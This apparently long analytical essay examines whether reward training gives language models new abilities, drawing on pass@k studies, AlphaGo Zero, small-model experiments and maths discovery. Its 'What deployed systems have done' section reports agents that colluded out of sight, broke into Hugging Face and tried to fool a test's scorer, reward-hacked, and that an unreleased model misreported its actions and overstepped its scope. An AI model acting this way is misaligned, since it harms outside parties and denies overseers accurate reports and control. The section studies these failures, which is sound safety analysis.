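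The researchers trained a second agent on questions that ask for the one person or thing fitting several clues. They left out questions that the starting model had answered correctly in all 16 attempts or in none. After training, they again gave the agent 16 attempts at each question. It solved, at least once, 37.2 per cent of the questions that the starting model had never solved, and all of the questions that the starting model had always solved.

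A single search can take dozens of steps, so small gains in reliability add up over a run, which may explain the difference from the maths results. When a run gets too long for the context window, the agent also has to summarise what it has found so far, and training rewards it for summaries that lead to good answers. Replacing only the part that writes the summaries showed how much this mattered:

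| Model that searches | Summaries by GLM 4.5 Air | Summaries by the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 44% | 54% |
| Trained agent | 46% | 57% |

Most of the improvement came from better notes. The agent was given no demonstrations of what to keep in them, so the reward at the end of the run must have selected for notes that were useful later.

*KARL* presents these results as evidence that RLVR can do more than sharpen what a model already does. But the comparison stops at 16 attempts, which may be too few for the starting model to catch up, since the base models in the maths experiments often needed tens or hundreds. If the starting model solves a question 5 per cent of the time, there is still a 44 per cent chance that it will fail all 16 attempts and the question will look unsolvable. The starting model had also been extensively fine-tuned, so the comparison measures what further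 reward training added to a model that could already search.

### What a limited number of attempts can settle

A failure is weaker evidence that a model can't solve a problem when its successes might be rare. The table gives the chance that a model solves a problem at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
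| 1% | 15% | 92% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 10% |

When a base model solves a problem several times with sound reasoning, that is good evidence that RLVR didn't create the ability to solve it. Base models have done this on many maths problems. Repeated failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. Cai and colleagues calculate that after 256 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. When a problem enters or leaves the solved set at k = 256, its success rate may only have changed from one in 2,000 to one in 100, or the reverse. Such a change may matter a great deal in practice, but pass@k at any single k can make a change in frequency look like the gain or loss of an ability.

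The sampling settings also affect the results. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which at each step keeps the most probable tokens until they account for 95 per cent of the probability and discards the rest. A solution that needs a discarded token can't appear however many attempts the model makes, even though the network gives it some probability. If training pushes a useful token just below the cutoff, the model seems to lose the solution altogether.

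The models in these comparisons are small compared with the models that people first asked this question about. The largest that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion weights, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion, and companies have since trained much larger systems by reward for far longer. Larger base models might leave less for RLVR to add, because they already solve more problems, or they might give it more partial successes to build on. We can't tell which from curves for models with 7 billion weights.

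Even if the base model's pass@k were a firm bound, training could still raise single-attempt scores a lot. In the comparison of six algorithms, the trained models' single-attempt scores were more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. Such a bound would not be a human-level limit either, since these experiments don't compare the base model's rarest successes with what people can do. To find out whether reward has added an ability or made an existing one more frequent, researchers need to know what the model saw in pretraining, which requires training models from scratch.

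## Training experiments that isolate the effect of reinforcement learning

The board game Go gave researchers an early chance to compare learning from people with learning from results, using the same kind of network for both. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, is the example Steven Byrnes uses.

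### Human games and self-play in Go

AlphaGo Zero consists of a neural network and a search program. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. The search uses these outputs to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and it usually finds a stronger move than the network would pick alone. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the result of the game. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

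For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players, using games from the online Go server KGS. It predicted 60.4 per cent of moves correctly on a test set, more than earlier published systems, and it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. But AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves, could beat this network within 24 hours of training.

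Both networks learned to copy moves and were penalised for giving the target move a low probability, just as language models are for the next token in pretraining. One network copied moves that people had played, while AlphaGo Zero's copied moves that a search had chosen for their expected results. Learning to copy therefore doesn't by itself limit a system to human level. The limit depends on what the system copies, and the search's moves kept improving as AlphaGo Zero's network did. AlphaGo Zero could also produce as many games as it needed (4.9 million in the first three days), so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better moves from the effect of having more of them.

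A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Without the search, its network was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength therefore came from choosing moves by their predicted results during the game, and training had stored only part of that strength in the weights.

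In the DeepMind article *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program's method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variants that nobody had known. But people had given it the exact rules of Go, which it could use to work out the position after any series of moves and to score a finished game.

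Unlike Go, text has no rules that determine how a landlord will answer a letter or which of two essays is better. AlphaGo Zero also had useful feedback from its first game, because even random play in Go produces a winner. A network that writes random tokens will practically never write a correct proof, so an automatic checker would have nothing to reward. Language models therefore need pretraining, or something like it, before they can learn from reward.

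### Finding shortcuts in an artificial grammar

Researchers can't be sure what most language models have already learned in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch on an artificial language. The language has 20 letters, each with one to three strings that can replace it. In one version, "a" can become "qs", "q" can become "nd" and "s" can become "iq". Replacing a letter with its string is an expansion, and the reverse is a contraction. In pretraining, the network learned to predict chains of these single steps, which a program had chosen at random, without aiming for any particular string.

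The researchers then used GRPO to train the network to contract a long string to a single letter. With the rules above, "ndiq" takes three steps:

ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The reward was 1 if the solution had the right format, each step started from the string the previous step produced, and the last letter was correct. Otherwise it was 0. The reward didn't depend on whether the steps obeyed the rules.

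The model had a limit of 256 tokens for each solution. In the easiest group of problems, a solution made of single steps fitted within this limit. In the other four groups, such a solution was too long, by one more step in each successive group. Before reinforcement learning, the model made up to 1,024 attempts at each of 16 new problems per group.

| Steps over the limit | Solved within 64 attempts | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
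|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| 1 | 1 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 2 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| 3 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems from the two hardest groups within 16 attempts by merging steps. With the rules above, for example, going from "nds" to "a" merges two contractions that would normally follow each other, and going from "ndiq" to "qs" makes two separate contractions at once. Pretraining had included neither kind of shortcut. Because the researchers had written the rules, they could check that the shortcuts were valid.

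Successful solutions consisted mostly of single steps until about iteration 5,000, when shortcuts that merged steps into one sequence began to spread. By about iteration 12,500, these shortcuts were more common than single steps. By the end of training, most of the shortcuts the model wrote were ones it had used before, so it no longer relied on a new lucky guess each time. Someone who stopped the run at iteration 5,000 might have concluded that reward only made the model better at what it already did.

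The training problems came only from the three easiest groups, so the model never received a reward for solving a problem as hard as those in the two hardest. It must have learned the shortcuts on easier problems and then applied them to harder ones, which reweighting each problem separately can't explain.

The 256-token limit exaggerates the result. A model that writes only single steps can't finish the hardest problems within that limit, however well it knows the rules, and the base model might have solved some of them with a higher limit. During reinforcement learning, the model learned a faster procedure built from rules it already knew.

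It is also unclear how easily the model could have cheated. Abdulsalam and colleagues write in the main text that the model is given only the string to be contracted, but they write in an appendix that it is also given the target letter. If it is given the target, it could earn the full reward by jumping there in one illegal step, so its tendency to take legal shortcuts instead is surprising. If it is given only the string, illegal steps will usually lead to the wrong letter, so the reward discourages them.

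### Why copying its own successes did worse

The researchers trained other copies of the base model by rejection fine-tuning. Each copy attempted the same problems and was then trained by next-token prediction on only its successful attempts. These copies improved faster at first than the copies trained by GRPO, but then levelled off while the GRPO copies kept improving. The GRPO copies also tried many shortcuts, but most of these broke the rules.

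Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by how each method treats a particular kind of step. Suppose that n out of G attempts at a problem succeed, and that the step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO makes the step more likely if

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and less likely if it is negative. For example, suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an illegal step appears in one success and both failures. The result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning ignores the failures and copies the illegal step along with the rest of the successful attempt.

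Imitating successes does not necessarily do worse. The illegal step appears in three quarters of all attempts but only half of the successes, so a model that learned from enough successes would also use it less. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove that with unlimited attempts and very small updates, both methods would change the weights in the same direction. In practice, each update uses only a few attempts, and the model can repeatedly copy mistakes that happened to appear in successful ones. The formula also leaves out several features of real training, so it supports their explanation but does not prove it.

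### The same test on a larger model

Abdulsalam and colleagues tested whether a pretrained language model would also learn shortcuts, using Qwen3-4B, which is about a hundred times larger. They had it simplify logical circuits made of gates such as AND, OR and XOR, which they gave meaningless names. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to remove one gate at a time, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers of up to 128 tokens.

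Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that didn't need a shortcut but rarely solved any that did, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 in the four groups that needed increasingly large shortcuts, with 16 attempts at each. All of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut, and none contained an invalid step.

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Y XOR Y is therefore always false, and X XOR (Y XOR Y) reduces to X. The trained model made this simplification correctly in all 20 circuits where it applied, with different variables each time, so it hadn't just memorised a string. It also reduced X OR (Y XOR Y) to X in 7 of 9 circuits, although nothing in its training had shown or required this. But it never reduced (X AND Y) OR X to X in the 11 circuits where it could have.

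Qwen3-4B's pretraining data presumably covered logic, and the model may have identified the renamed gates. If so, we would expect it to use the rule that (X AND Y) OR X equals X, which is in many textbooks. It did not, which is some evidence that it built its shortcuts from the steps it had practised. This result also suggests that this kind of learning extends to similar shortcuts but not to different ones.

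### Imitation and reward on the same problems

A different comparison is possible when a model's actions have results outside its own text. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. Some questions involve comparing two things that the agent can look up separately. Others require chained searches. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find the director's name.

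All the agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning on 200 example runs, which they built from notes on the paragraphs relevant to each question. They trained another with GRPO on the same 200 questions, rewarding correct answers. The table shows how many of 100 new problems of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching when the search tool was available.

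| Type of problem | Starting model | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reward let the agent solve new problems that needed chained searches. But the trained agent solved only five such problems that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model solved. By an exact paired test, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 22 per cent of the time. Adding the questions with separate searches brings the totals to ten gained and two lost. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 per cent of the time, but this comparison was made after seeing the results.

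The evidence that training by reward worked better than training by imitation is stronger. Of the ten chained-search problems that only one of the two agents solved, the agent trained by reward solved nine. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, because both copies trained on the same questions. However, the imitation copy had only 200 runs to learn from, while the other had 16,000 of its own, including its mistakes, because it attempted every question eight times in each of ten passes. Training a copy to imitate its own successful runs, as in the grammar experiment, would have been a fairer comparison.

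On chained searches, the starting model and the agent trained by reward also did about equally well with only one attempt, and a gap appeared only as the number of attempts grew. This is odd, because GRPO rewards success on individual attempts and should improve that first. Zhai and colleagues found that training mainly favoured strategies the model already had and improved how it used the text it found, which is closer to reweighting strategies than to inventing new ones. The starting model had also been through instruction tuning, so the experiment can't isolate what reward adds to pretraining alone.

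### Reward at different points in pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of which were maths, and saved copies along the way. They then applied GRPO to these copies without any fine-tuning first, rewarding correct final answers and, to a smaller extent, the right format.

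After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's single-attempt score on grade-school maths problems from about 2 to about 18 per cent. After 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In this case, the model could learn a good deal from reward without ever training on worked solutions to these problems.

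Some runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed for no apparent reason except their random seed, and the early gains that Bansal and colleagues report come from the runs that worked. In one failed run, the training reward rose almost exactly as it did in a successful run, but the model hardly improved on new problems.

Direct reinforcement learning also improved pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing seen in other studies comes from the supervised stage, when the model has already learned solutions to the same problems. This can't fully explain the crossing pass@k curves, because some of those comparisons started from base models too. Those base models might have seen many worked solutions in pretraining, which could have had a similar effect. Bansal and colleagues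 also stopped at 32 attempts, and some curves cross only after hundreds.

Supervised fine-tuning sometimes did better than reinforcement learning. Most of the comparisons used one solution per problem for supervised fine-tuning. With all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, supervised fine-tuning alone beat direct reinforcement learning at 8 and 32 attempts. But supervised fine-tuning also lowered scores on general tests outside maths by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning hardly affected them.

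### Combining known skills

A model might know every step of a solution but never combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual functions and withheld their combinations. According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and this ability transferred to new settings. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the models had already been extensively pretrained, so reward may have strengthened an existing general ability to combine functions.

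Qu ran a similar experiment with three small models. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 12345 into 23451, and G then turns that into 53451. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to do F and G separately with nearly perfect accuracy. Qu also trained some copies on 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. Qu then used GRPO to train the models on sequences of two to four operations, giving a reward only if every step was correct.

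| Model | Combined examples | Before GRPO, 1 attempt | Before GRPO, 64 attempts | After GRPO, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% | 18% | 45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% | 89% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55% | 63% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5% | 7% | 31% |
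| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19% | 53% | 87% |

Without examples that combined the operations, the two Qwen models could perform each operation on its own but learned nothing from reward, because all their attempts failed. Gemma seemed to be in the same position before training, but it improved greatly. Qu later checked its logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each.

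If the model solved each of those six problems only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would all fail about 64 per cent of the time. The model could therefore score zero on the test and still succeed occasionally in training, which would give reward something to reinforce. This is only one model, and Qu looked for the explanation after seeing the result, but it shows that training may need very few successes.

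Testing each skill separately can also mislead. Another set of copies learned F alone and then saw G only within 300 combined examples. They scored close to zero when asked to do G by itself, but occasionally used it correctly in a longer sequence. GRPO raised their single-attempt success rate from less than 1 per cent to between 17 and 40 per cent.

In experiments on more natural problems, training on separate skills is also often not enough for tasks that combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 per cent on individual maths skills after reinforcement learning, but almost always failed when a problem required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

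Training a model on short chains of problems can improve its performance on longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of maths problems where the answer to one is needed for the other. On chains of three problems, an 8-billion-weight model trained this way averaged 74 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for one trained on ordinary problems. But models without this training already solved between 40 and 70 per cent of the longer chains, so the gain was mainly in reliability.

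In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, classified solutions by their structure and found that reinforcement learning helped a model with larger puzzles and with structures it hadn't seen in training. The model mastered balanced expressions such as (1 + 5) × (9 − 2) before deeper ones, and still had trouble with expressions such as 20 − (2 × (1 + 5)), which have most of their structure on the right. Perhaps this is because a model writing from left to right has to write "20 −" before it writes out what to subtract.

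### What pretraining has to supply

In the grammar experiment, knowing the rules wasn't enough for a model to discover shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained several networks with different weights on contractions. If three expansions and one contraction are possible, the program picks the contraction a quarter of the time at a weight of 1 and four times in seven at a weight of 4, so higher weights produce more contractions in a row. Networks pretrained with a low weight never reliably learned shortcuts from reward, and those with higher weights learned them earlier and used them more.

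To test whether the number of contractions or their order mattered, the researchers pretrained another network on text with about as many contractions as at a weight of 2, but fewer in a row. It did about as badly as a network pretrained at a weight of 1. A model seems to learn to merge two steps only if it has often seen one follow the other.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the improvement from reinforcement learning also depended more on the content of pretraining than on the size of the model. Direct reinforcement learning did worse on harder competition problems than it had on grade-school maths. A larger model, with four billion weights, started with a higher score than the smaller one, but reinforcement learning improved it no more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining made its improvement much larger. More than a billion of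 these tokens were solutions to problems in the style of the test, so the added text may have supplied methods for solving such problems as well as general mathematical knowledge.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model favour one method over others if it knows more than one. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used arithmetic problems with 11 numbers with scrambled names. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers fine-tuned one model to work forward through the operations, another to work backward, and a third to use either method at random. All three solved about 80 per cent of short problems.

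After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the model that knew both methods solved at least 95 per cent of them, because it had learned which method suited which problem. The forward model levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward model at about 50 per cent. Neither discovered the other method, although using it would have earned more reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new patterns of reasoning emerge in their experiments.

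This result seems to conflict with the grammar experiment, but the difference may be due to training length. Shortcuts appeared there only after thousands of iterations, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for at most 1,000 steps. Working backward also requires a different kind of change from finding a shortcut. A shortcut merges steps the model already performs in order, whereas a model that only works forward would have to reverse the order and undo each operation. Qwen3-4B likewise learned to merge familiar steps but never found the textbook rule that had a different structure.

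These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model that at least occasionally solves a problem completely and has practised steps in useful sequences. If a problem needs a different method, the model probably needs to have seen that method already, unless training is much longer or gives better feedback. AlphaGo Zero needed no such preparation because every game had a winner and its search kept finding better moves than the network alone would choose. A language model might likewise need less from pretraining if a proof checker rewarded each valid step.

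## What deployed systems have done

The controlled experiments used small models and short tasks. Companies have used reward to train much larger models for much longer, and have connected them to tools and to each other. These systems have carried out an attack on another company that nobody had asked for, and have produced proofs that no person had found.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, using only that flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials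 and some private data before Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without some of its usual safeguards.

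Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents that searched Hugging Face's datasets already had the correct flag, which they had worked out by a forbidden shortcut. These agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that this was usually not the main reason.

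Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and getting solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these labels closely, and they consider the two motives hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, though it agrees that most agents already had the flag.

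The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so any agent that had the flag could have passed by submitting it.

### Forecasts and habits

If the agents chose their actions by expected results, they should have behaved differently when the permitted approach worked. There is some evidence that they did. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. A task that no model had solved was therefore

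(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. A fixed habit of cheating would have appeared on the easier tasks too. However, agents with easier tasks may simply have finished before they found the messages.

The mistake about the scorer is better evidence. An agent that submitted correct flags only out of habit would have submitted its flag and passed. These agents held back because something they had read led them to predict that the flag alone would fail.

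Some agents also compared risks and benefits. One set up an experiment that might reveal more about the scorer, then cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer. It had written that the experiment would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20 per cent.

Other conduct looks less like forecasting. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined hoping to find something. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. One agent wrote that attacking an outside company was beyond its task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack. Another paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent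 posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles inherited goal drift, in which models continued a bad strategy they found in their context.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that other agents could learn from the results. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents cooperate on a shared task. If so, behaviour that earned rewards in training carried over to a setting where OpenAI didn't want it.

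Reward training may have encouraged the cheating as well. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code had become more common, and that training had then reinforced them. In a separate case, an agent that had to recreate a software package broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward.

The most likely explanation is therefore that reward training made the agents inclined to look for a way around the checker and to keep trying, and that they chose many of their steps by forecasting results. But agents doing a good imitation of a team of hackers might also weigh risks and follow their leaders, so the transcripts can't rule out imitation.

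The obvious test is to tell the agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that choose actions by their results should then submit the flag and stop. Nobody outside OpenAI could try this on the main model, because OpenAI restricted access to it after the incident, and the company said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. In a related test after the incident, OpenAI found that attempts to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could become more than 100 times rarer when a model ran with the instructions and surrounding program of the public ChatGPT. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on the setting, which fits a goal taken from context better than a fixed goal that a model has in every setting.

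The incident also bears on instrumental goals. Of the 100 agents whose motives the AI model labelled, 66 showed a broad interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which would help with many aims. But some agents volunteered to end their own runs, so they were not trying to survive. One reasoned that it had little to lose because it had probably already failed by the scorer's standards. Volunteering makes sense for an agent that values its score, or the group's success, more than its own continuation.

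These agents only partly fit Steven Byrnes's picture of a ruthless AI. They often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. Only three to six agents in all the transcripts considered alerting a person, and none did. Yet some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering. That veto is hard to explain if the agent cared only about success.

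All of this relies on what the agents wrote while reasoning, which may not be what caused their actions. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the account comes from OpenAI.

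According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 other incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. A list of incidents doesn't show how often agents behave this way. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 6 per cent of the ExploitGym agents exchanged messages.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

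In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, gives two reasons, based on a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. In some internal tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking.

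At the same time, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, a behaviour OpenAI calls laziness. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described how difficult it is to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

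The chat models in Everitt and colleagues' block-building tests often made too little effort. Training that corrects this may also make a model push past limits its user cares about, though greater effort doesn't have to bring more overstepping. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The company still had to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra did worse, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning.

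### Searching with an automatic checker

Language models have also helped discover things that no person had found. An early example is Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), which runs a language model inside an outer loop.

One of its problems concerned cap sets. Take all the lists of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The lists made only of 0s and 1s form an easy cap set with 2⁸ = 256 members. The largest that mathematicians had found had 496. FunSearch looked for a larger one as follows:

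1. Researchers wrote a program that goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. They left the function that sets the priorities for the model to improve.
2. FunSearch picked earlier versions of this function from a database, favouring those with high scores, and put them in a prompt in order from worse to better.
3. The language model continued the series by writing another version.
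4. A checker ran the program with the new version and counted the members of the resulting cap set. It discarded versions that crashed or broke the rule.
5. FunSearch stored the remaining versions with their scores and went back to the second step.

The model wrote on the order of a million versions over a run. FunSearch kept several separate populations of these versions and periodically replaced the worst populations with copies from the best, so that the search wouldn't settle too early on one idea. It eventually found a cap set with 512 members. This result is quick to check, because each pair of lists determines the only third list that would break the rule, and a set of 512 has just 130,816 pairs.

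The main language model was Codey, a version of PaLM 2 that Google had fine-tuned on a large collection of code. Nobody had trained it by reward to find cap sets. The researchers reported that the choice of model mattered little as long as the model had been trained on enough code. The model generated plausible variations on existing programs, and the loop selected among them by their results. This is probably the clearest case of a model that mainly imitates programmers forming part of a system that beat the best human result.

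Independent samples would have been much less effective, because each would have had to reach 512 in one step. In the loop, later rounds build on improvements from earlier ones. A proof checker gives the same advantage when it rewards every valid step.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a similar loop with stronger models and lets them edit whole programs. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google had fine-tuned as general-purpose assistants. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. The researchers tried it on more than 50 open problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

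AlphaEvolve did worse in tests without the evolutionary selection or with only a small model, so both the search and the model's ability contributed. However, the method needs a checker that can score partial progress, and many open problems ask for a general proof, which has no obvious score until it is complete.

### Open problems in mathematics

By 2026, language models were also producing proofs. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, and said that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had found it. In August, OpenAI announced ten results from GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released.

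Such announcements show that AI can solve some open problems, but not how often it succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and how much mathematicians helped. They add that parts of a solution may already be in the literature. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that Astra had failed on other major problems, but the company didn't disclose how many.

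OpenAI had already made an embarrassing mistake of this kind in October 2025, when its vice president of science claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had instead found solutions that other people had already published.

Adamczewski and Bloom therefore built a test with a fixed set of problems and a fixed budget. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures that he considered among the most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checker accepts a proof only if it settles exactly the stated conjecture and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with no human help, and can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it.

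GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. This is only weak evidence that Astra is better than the others. If all five were equally good, one model would still get both successes one time in five, and that model would be Astra one time in 25. The scores may understate what the models can do, because a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while proving standard results that Lean's library lacks.

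In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Like the earlier announcements, the manuscripts don't show how many problems the model failed to solve.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's page by the research organisation Epoch AI, counted 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October and credited many of the solutions to OpenAI's release. The page links to OpenAI's papers and Lean proofs but doesn't state that Epoch ran them through its own checker. The count includes solutions from any source, with any budget, so the rise from two to 17 doesn't measure how much better the new model is.

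A Lean proof removes most doubts about the steps of an argument, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. They count only four problems as unambiguously solved, because some of the statements covered parts or variants of a problem.

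Manuscripts without formal proofs need human referees. In the second round of First Proof, another test of AI on research mathematics, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions. Reviewing 722 manuscripts as carefully would take more than 18 times as much work.

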